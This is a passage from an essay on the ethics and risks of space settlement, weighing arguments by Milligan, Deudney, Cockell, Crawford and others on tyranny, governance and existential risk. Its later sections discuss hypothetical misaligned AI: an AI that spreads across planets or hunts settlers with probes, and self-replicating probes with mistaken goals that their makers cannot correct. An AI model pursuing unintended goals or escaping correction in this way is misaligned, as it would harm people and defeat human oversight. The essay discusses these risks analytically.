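On asteroids, he replies that the technology for aiming one at Earth would also help defenders push it away. The danger might therefore peak only briefly, as that of nuclear war did in the Cold War. He is right that such an attack would be hard, since Earth is a tiny target and almost every path misses it. But the defenders would have to notice the change of course in time and have a spacecraft ready, and humanity could go extinct even during a brief peak. Crawford, a planetary scientist who favours expansion, thinks that if space stays lawless, a deliberate strike in the next few centuries is almost certainly more likely than a natural impact that would destroy civilization.

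Milligan's objection to giving up expansion is more practical. He wishes people had renounced nuclear weapons before they became normal, but he can't see how that could have happened, and he thinks even a tenfold increase in danger wouldn't create a political route to renunciation. This shows that Deudney's advice would be hard to follow, but the advice could still be good. Settlement also seems easier to forgo than nuclear weapons, because a country would lose little by not having a town on Mars, but without nuclear weapons it may fear a neighbour that has them.

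Milligan's case is weakest on climate change. He considers planetary science the best reason for expansion and says that we recognized the greenhouse effect on Earth because we had already encountered it on Venus. This is backwards, since around 1860 John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much it could warm the Earth, more than sixty years before a spacecraft reached Venus. Scientists did learn about runaway warming from Venus, but they studied the planet with telescopes and robots. Deudney doesn't object to such research, and Crawford reads him as wanting more of it.

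The normal-domain view has a more general problem. Milligan thinks the most likely future is neither utopia nor collapse, but a catastrophe can be worth avoiding even if it isn't the most likely outcome. If the future lasts a billion years, Bostrom's reasoning about delay implies that waiting five hundred years forfeits only about one part in two million of its value. If expanding now would raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe by more than that, a longtermist should prefer to wait. Milligan partly concedes this, admitting that the possible harms might outweigh the benefits even if nobody can predict where expansion will lead. His best reply is that staying put is not obviously safer. If he is right, the choice depends on the difference between the two risks, which he doesn't try to estimate.

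### Milligan's later work

Milligan has since become more critical of the sceptics. In *Are Space Technologies Untimely?* (2024), he sees a tension between their complaints that space has nothing to do with our problems on Earth and that going there will make those problems worse. But both could be true, since a Mars programme might do nothing for the poor and still start an arms race. He thinks other considerations outweigh the most plausible fears, about military tension and geoengineering, and he suggests that space technologies could allow the Earth "to breathe". In the review of Deudney he explains this as bringing in metals from asteroids and sending out nuclear waste and captured carbon dioxide. Sending out the carbon dioxide is unrealistic for now, because people emit roughly forty billion tonnes of it a year, and even one per cent of that is vastly more than rockets have ever lifted.

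He also blames some of the scepticism on what he calls ground bias. In King's College London's *How space exploration is bringing us back down to earth*, he notes that water covers about 71% of the planet, yet people thinking about climate change usually start with the land because they live there. This bias may help explain why people distrust space programmes, but it doesn't show that their distrust is mistaken.

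Milligan also admits in his review that his own earlier writing, like much of space ethics, paid too little attention to power. *Why space exploration must not be left to a few powerful nations* (Aganaba, Fish and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* comment he wrote with ten others, gives it more attention and argues that Indigenous peoples and poorer countries have too little say. In northern Sweden, Sámi herders complain that launches from the Esrange Space Center disturb their reindeer. Other communities want more space activity. When a launch company left Arnhem Land in Australia in 2024, many Gumatj people were disappointed to lose an alternative to mining.

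The comment calls for Indigenous communities to have the right to reject projects, such as rocket launch sites, that use their territories and affect their way of life. For activities on the Moon, it proposes shared decision-making, which would include more people but give them less power than a veto. Neither proposal rules out settlement.

### Who controls the air?

Charles Cockell is more concerned with what would happen inside a settlement. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), he predicts that space will nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive".

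Cockell starts from the fact that nobody on the Moon or Mars can breathe, drink or eat without machinery. He doesn't regard this as tyranny in itself, any more than it is tyranny that people can't fly. But somebody has to run the machinery. Because people need oxygen every minute, whoever runs it can threaten everyone else in a way that a dictator on Earth can't, since a dictator can cut off a city's food but not its air.

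Safety rules add to this power. One careless person could depressurize a habitat, so even a well-meaning government would have to supervise people closely. Cockell (2015), in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, points out that it would be hard to tell which restrictions are necessary. Settlers might mistake a vital rule for despotism, or accept a despotic rule because it sounded like a safety measure. Cameras and microphones that monitor the walls for damage could also monitor the people inside.

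Settlers would also struggle to escape or resist. They would need a spacesuit to step outside and a rocket to go home, and their rulers might control what they heard from Earth. A violent uprising could let the air out and kill everyone. In *Dissent, Revolution and Liberty Beyond Earth*, Cockell (2016) expects the authorities to use this danger to justify suppressing dissent, and expects settlers to be wary of radical change themselves.

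His *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that distances in space encourage isolation and economic self-sufficiency. This complicates the survival argument, which calls for a self-sustaining settlement. If the settlers need nothing from Earth, people on Earth will have little leverage over whoever rules the settlement.

Harsh places on Earth offer some evidence about whether danger produces tyranny. Polar stations often have strict hierarchies, but few of their staff live there permanently. Cockell also cites an account of Inuit communities that kept the peace mostly through ridicule and ostracism, and sometimes through banishment or execution. These communities put severe pressure on people to conform, but they did so without a dictator. One likely reason is that many people knew how to hunt and build shelters, so no ruler could deny them food or shelter.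 If so, danger alone doesn't produce tyrants, and Cockell is right to focus on who controls the necessities of life.

### Engineering for freedom

Cockell favours settlement and describes these dangers so that people can design free institutions early. In *Charles S. Cockell's "Interplanetary Liberty"* (2022), a short essay on his book, he says the book is neither a blueprint for utopia nor an argument that tyranny is inevitable. He thinks some central power is unavoidable and even useful, because anarchy would be disastrous where the environment can kill people instantly. He proposes assuming that tyranny will emerge and using politics, markets, law, education and engineering to prevent it.

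Cockell calls the technical part of this "freedom engineering". Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) describes a talk in which he recommended plentiful, reliable spacesuits and many separate sources of oxygen. Each Martian habitat could have its own version of MOXIE, a NASA device that makes oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Martian air. But MOXIE needs a catalyst, so anyone who monopolized the catalyst would still control the oxygen. Designers therefore have to look at the whole industrial process.

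In an interview, Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell also recommends several competing oxygen companies and more than one way home. He would have settlers, chosen by lot, sit in on meetings about oxygen production and write public reports. Much of this would cost little extra, since engineers want backup systems anyway. Safety and liberty conflict over surveillance, where he would use as few cameras and microphones as possible. A pressure gauge, for example, can detect a leak without recording anyone's conversation.

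Having several producers would also make dissent safer. Cockell suggests a code of conduct that discourages violence but explicitly allows peaceful disobedience, and Johnson-Schwartz argues in the same 2016 volume that lunar workers should have the right to strike. A strike at the only plant making air would endanger everyone and give the authorities a strong excuse to break it, but if there were five plants, workers at one of them could walk out without cutting off the air supply.

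Cockell thinks checks and balances can reduce the risk of a determined despot taking power, but cannot eliminate it. Space Settlement Progress suggested to him that some critical system will always lack a backup, and that a tyrant would seize that one. He agreed that a despot with enough support can find a way to take over any society, but argued that with enough checks and balances, many things have to go wrong before tyranny succeeds.

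How far the risk of tyranny falls depends on whether the checks against it fail independently. If a despot had an independent 50% chance of capturing each of five oxygen plants, the chance of capturing all five would be about 3%. But a gang with the only guns in the settlement could probably intimidate all five owners, and if the plants ran on one reactor, whoever controlled it could shut them all down. Engineering also does little to protect people from social pressure. In a settlement of a few hundred people, the majority could make a dissenter's life unbearable without touching her oxygen.

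Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for Mars settlement, thinks there is less to fear because people won't move to a tyranny. Cockell replies that people who have already moved may be unable to leave, and that a totalitarian government on Earth could found a colony.

None of this refutes the survival argument, since a tyranny might keep the species alive for as long as a free society would. But longtermists should be worried, because a tyranny that spread and never ended could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

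### Crawford's federation

Steven Dick reports in *Book Reviews* (2023) that the lawyer Allan McKenna answers Deudney by saying we shouldn't presume the worst of history will prevail. Crawford's answer relies less on people behaving well. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), he argues that the underlying danger is anarchy between states, which humanity has to overcome anyway because of nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. He proposes a federal world government that would deal only with problems nations can't solve separately. Space colonies would belong to the federation from their founding. The federation would keep the peace between them and Earth and guarantee settlers' rights in a way that local rulers would find hard to overturn.

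Deudney favours a federal world government on Earth. He fears that independent colonies would threaten it and push it towards authoritarianism, since frightened people give up liberty for security. Crawford replies that colonies inside the federation would not be foreign threats. His model is the United States, which grew from thirteen states to fifty, including distant Hawaii. He denies that the solar system is too big to govern in this way, because a message takes at most about twenty minutes to reach Mars, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

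But a government also has to enforce its orders. A federal court's order to turn the oxygen back on could reach a Martian governor within twenty minutes, but with today's rockets the court's marshals would need months to arrive. The American record is also worse than Crawford suggests. He says that none of the states has lapsed into totalitarianism, and he mentions slavery mainly as the cause of the Civil War. Yet slavery lasted more than seventy years under the federal constitution, and Southern states then kept most Black citizens from voting for much of the following century. Federalism protected the liberty of many Americans while local governments tyrannized others, and Cockell fears this kind of local tyranny.

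Crawford writes that expansion can safely proceed only within "a pre-existing federal structure". He hopes that world government and space settlement will develop together over the next century or so, and that seeing Earth from space will help people think of themselves as one community. If settlement becomes possible first, his condition implies that we should wait, as Deudney says. Crawford resists this because the chance to settle space may not last, and because he expects governments and companies to go ahead whatever academics say. If they do, the first settlers will have no federation to appeal to, and their freedom will depend on the kinds of safeguards Cockell recommends.

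## Artificial intelligence: what these authors say and what it changes

In his 2024 review of Deudney, Milligan lists artificial intelligence (AI) with robotics and new biotechnologies as technologies that transform society and have both peaceful and military uses. He thinks they are "already too widespread to remove", and he expects robots to speed up human activity in space. His remark about removal fits programs that anyone can copy, but it fits the most advanced AI less well, because only a few companies can afford to build it and governments could restrain those companies if they agreed to.

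The 2016 volume on dissent that Cockell edited includes a chapter by Lewis Pinault on the role of collective and artificial intelligence in revolutions beyond Earth. Cockell's introduction describes the chapter as being about designing societies for liberty and about private companies moving into space, and doesn't mention AI. But AI is directly relevant to his fear of tyranny. A ruler with a camera in every room needs people to watch the recordings, and a ruler who controls the oxygen plant needs technicians, who can go on strike. AI could do both jobs. It could also help the ruler's opponents, for example by teaching any household to repair its own oxygen supply. These inferences from Cockell's argument suggest that settlers should worry about who controls the computers as well as the air.

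In the 2020 interview that the Planetary Society rebroadcast, the host, Casey Dreier, described the near future in Johnson-Schwartz's book as roughly the next 200 years, assuming no "transformative, physics-breaking, new technologies". Johnson-Schwartz agreed, adding that "something could always come up tomorrow" that changes things completely. Neither mentions AI at this point, and AI doesn't break any laws of physics. But Johnson-Schwartz bases the forecast of at least a century on how long technology has taken to get this far, so anything that sped up technology in general would undermine it.

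### Would AI bring settlement closer?

AI is already speeding up research on AI. The evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of Anthropic, a leading AI company, by the independent evaluator METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the study and estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

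The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even the highest figure is weak evidence about Mars, because AI researchers can run an experiment on a computer in hours or days, whereas engineers testing whether a life-support system lasts ten years may have to run it for much of that time.

Suppose settlement would take a century, with 50 years spent on research and 50 on construction and finding out how people cope. If research went twice as fast, the total would fall to 75 years. If it went ten times as fast, the total would fall to 55, and even instant research would leave 50.

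Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that building a Martian colony that could feed a million people would take at least a century. Robots could shorten the construction too, and might finish in less than a century if they could build more robots on Mars. But early factories would depend on parts from Earth, and the planets line up for an efficient trip only about every 26 months.

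Research on how human bodies develop is harder to speed up. Finding out whether people who grow up in Martian gravity stay healthy would take about twenty years, because somebody has to grow up in it, and finding out whether they can have healthy children would take longer. AI might predict much of the answer from experiments on animals, or engineers might avoid the question by building rotating habitats with gravity like Earth's. But parents who relied on a prediction would still be taking a risk with their child, which is what worries Johnson-Schwartz.

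AI could therefore bring the first towns decades closer but have less effect on how soon a settlement is safe for children to grow up in. Gottlieb thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will arrive before or alongside space settlement if it arrives at all. If he is right, a two-century timetable that assumes no transformative technology is unreliable.

That isn't a reason to start building now, because if much better machines are coming, a town begun in thirty years may overtake one begun today. In the earlier example of the closing window, the later settlement had a 0.5 chance of success, and founding one now was the better bet only if the chance of the window closing exceeded 80%. If AI raised the later settlement's chance of success to 0.9, that threshold would rise to about 89%.

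### Robots and the wait for science

Better robots strengthen Johnson-Schwartz's case for putting science before settlement by reducing the need for people on site. A rover that waits for instructions from Earth gets little done in a day because of the radio delay. A rover that chose which rocks to study and planned its own drilling could do much of what a human geologist does, with far less contamination.

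But the same robots would finish the science sooner. Gottlieb argues that scientific reasons for delay weaken as scientists learn more. Once they have learned all there is to know about Martian microbes, he thinks, it is unclear why people should stay away if settling would be in their interests. Johnson-Schwartz advises beginning with the investigations that settlement most threatens, and a fleet of capable robots could complete those faster, which could also shorten the delay.

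How much AI would speed up the search depends on what scientists are looking for. Suppose that life exists in 5% of the promising places on Mars, and that robots always detect it where it exists. If they drilled at a hundred of these places, chosen at random, they would have about a 0.6% chance of finding no life. If life survived in only one place in a thousand, that chance would rise to about 90%. Robots cheap enough to drill ten thousand holes would almost certainly find it. So AI could make the search much more thorough as well as faster, and scientists could agree in advance on how much drilling is enough.

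If the robots found life, the wait might get longer. Biologists would want to study this second kind of life, which may have a separate origin, in an undisturbed state. Some people would also want to protect it for its own sake. Gottlieb quotes a 2004 paper in which Cockell ranked microbes' intrinsic worth at least as high as that of every other species, including humans. Gottlieb finds this shocking. He argues that microbes aren't conscious, so nothing can go well or badly for them, and that Cockell names no other property that would give them such worth.

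Cockell could answer that being alive is enough to matter morally, but that would hardly explain why a bacterium matters as much as a person. Gottlieb notes that Cockell's later work seems to go against the conclusion that microbes should keep people off Mars. A better reason to leave the microbes alone would be Stoner's principle of treading lightly, which would still apply after robots had finished their research.

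### Can distance protect people from AI?

People on Mars would escape an asteroid that hit Earth, but they might not escape a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers never intended, because software can travel by radio. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that an AI that devastated one planet would probably devastate the others too. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from misaligned AI alone at about one in ten. On those figures, a refuge that protected humanity from everything except AI would leave more than half of the risk.

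Gottlieb accepts that AI is probably an exception, but replies that nobody expected settlement to remove every risk. It only has to remove the risks that the settled worlds don't share. This is reasonable, but removing part of the risk may be worth surprisingly little to a longtermist.

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) explains why. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

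Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a tenth. In the more dangerous world this is a bigger cut, from 20% to 18%, but there is less future to save. The two effects cancel exactly, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century in either world.

Cutting the risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, the same cut is worth about sixteen centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, you should put a lot of effort into staying alive. If it lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you should enjoy the time you have.

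Longtermists who think the risk is high now therefore need a reason to expect it to fall soon and stay low. Settling space seems to provide one, because a widely scattered species is hard to kill, but Thorstad doubts that it would lower the risk enough. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that a misaligned AI can't spread by radio unless somebody receives the message. Some groups would settle other worlds to get away from Earth. They might cut off communication and have their own AI guard them, or they might give up modern technology. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

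One reader of Rendall's post objected that an AI could send probes to kill the settlers, since probes are far easier to send than colonists. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that the hermits might see the probes coming and have the advantage in defence. The reader replied that an AI would have a motive if it wanted every available resource for computing, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall's answer may hold for an AI that is indifferent to distant humans, but it is less convincing for one that wants their planet.

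Giving up technology wouldn't work on Mars, where people without machines would suffocate. It might work on a planet with breathable air, but nobody knows of one within reach. The remaining option is the silent, guarded settlement. Its rulers would control every message from outside, so the settlers best protected from a hostile AI would also be among those most exposed to the tyranny that Cockell fears.

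Timing is another problem for the survival argument. A settlement can't be a refuge until it can survive without Earth, and dangerous AI may well arrive before then. For now, someone who fears AI has more reason to spend money on making it safe than on settling Mars, which fits Bostrom's advice to put safety before speed.

AI could also make a refuge less necessary. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority that can manage every risk. Rendall thinks this omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument. The omission also matters for settlement, because an AI powerful enough to destroy every settlement in the solar system could probably protect Earth from pandemics and asteroids if it shared human aims. A settlement would add little safety whether such an AI was hostile or friendly. It would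 add the most safety if AI never became that powerful and the other risks stayed high.

Deudney worries that settlements would make an AI catastrophe more likely, because settlers could develop superintelligence free of Earth's restrictions. Gottlieb objects that settlers would know distance couldn't save them, and that superintelligence will probably exist before they get the chance to build it. His point about timing is stronger, because knowing the danger may not deter settlers, just as it hasn't deterred some people on Earth from building AI. But if governments did agree to ban superintelligence, they would need a way to enforce the ban in settlements, including by inspecting data centres on Mars.

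### If the settlers are machines or altered humans

Machines could settle space much more easily than people, since they need no air, food or gravity. Whether this would be a good future depends partly on whether they are conscious. Gottlieb argues that only a conscious being can be well or badly off, and he mentions AI among the unclear cases. If computers can't be conscious, the vast number of computer-run minds in Bostrom's larger estimate would add no well-being to the universe.

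If they can be, Johnson-Schwartz's worry about children applies to these minds too, because somebody would have created them for a purpose they never agreed to. They could also be worse off than Cockell's settlers, because whoever ran their computers could cut off their power and might be able to copy them against their will or rewrite their desires. Both arguments would apply even if neither writer had machines in mind.

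Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment for deciding whether a future with both happiness and suffering is worth having. If you could create a utopia that also contained 100 people in extreme suffering, how many happy people would it need before you would create it? Someone who answers 1,000 wants ten happy lives for every terrible one. If they expect a settled galaxy to fall short of that ratio, they should try to improve the future before trying to ensure it happens.

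Gottlieb is fairly optimistic about the balance. He thinks much suffering is a side effect of producing something cheaply, as in factory farming, and that technologies such as lab-grown meat can remove it. This argument is less reassuring about digital minds, because if conscious software turned out to be the cheapest way to get work done, technology would create the kind of suffering Gottlieb hopes it will remove.

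Torres expects a far worse outcome, predicting in the Nautilus article that natural selection and, above all, people's use of technology to alter their bodies and brains will split humanity into many species. These species would struggle to understand one another, and might doubt that the others were even conscious. Each would arm itself out of fear, frightening its neighbours into doing the same. No government could keep the peace, because a message to a planet twenty light-years away takes twenty years, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light takes eighty. Threats of retaliation would also fail if a species under attack couldn't tell which of its many neighbours was responsible.

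Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejects this picture of conflict. He argues that natural selection made humans aggressive, and that beings who can copy themselves as software will lose this aggression. But the spiral Torres describes doesn't require aggression, only uncertainty about what the neighbours will do. Ćirković also weakens his own case later in the paper by arguing that an AI bent on making spaceships would defeat one bent on making paperclips, and would fill the universe with its values. That looks a lot like natural selection, and it would favour whoever expanded fastest, whether or not they were peaceful.

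His practical points are better. An invading fleet would have to cross light-years to reach defenders who had plenty of time to prepare, while billions of undefended stars offered the same resources. This makes wars of plunder unlikely, though a frightened species might still strike first. He adds that altered humans and other new kinds of mind will probably appear on Earth even if nobody leaves, and that enemies who share a planet can reach each other much more easily.

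Ćirković also complains that Torres treats very different distances as if they were the same. Gottlieb cites a study of historical empires suggesting that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months to cross its territory. A message to Mars would arrive well within that limit, but one to the nearest star beyond the sun would take at least 4.2 years. The argument that distance makes settlements ungovernable is therefore a reason to worry about settling around other stars, but it hardly counts against a town on Mars.

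Torres and Ćirković also disagree about simulations. Torres warned in a 2018 paper that somebody might use whole planets as computers to simulate billions of minds in agony. Ćirković objects that Torres ignores the good that other simulations might contain. His objection will satisfy only people who think enough happiness can make up for such suffering.

Caleb Peppiatt, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, is especially concerned about such suffering, including that of digital minds. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), he argues that nobody should take a step now if all of these are true:

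- The step is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
- Nobody can yet reliably prevent that catastrophe.
- Waiting would not mean giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt's examples include sending microbes to seed life around other stars, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching self-replicating probes, which are hypothetical uncrewed spacecraft that would build copies of themselves from materials they found. His argument does not rule out settlement within the solar system, which he thinks people may be able to govern more reliably.

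Skran would dispute the claim about waiting, since he fears that the chance to expand may not last. Even if waiting is safe for humanity as a whole, it may achieve little for one country if a rival launches first. Peppiatt's argument therefore supports an international agreement more strongly than it supports restraint by one country alone. An agreement would need a way to decide when the dangers were under control, or the delay could become a permanent ban.

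The argument is most convincing about self-replicating probes. Nobody on Earth could steer a probe light-years away, so it would need an AI that could make its own decisions. If the AI's goals contained a mistake, its makers might be unable to correct it. If each probe built two more, the fortieth generation would contain about a trillion probes, and every one could inherit the mistake. By contrast, people could at least send help to a failing town on Mars or bring its residents home.

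Probes also avoid most of what makes human settlement slow, since they don't require keeping people alive or raising healthy children. With enough help from AI, engineers might be able to launch them before Mars has a self-sustaining settlement.
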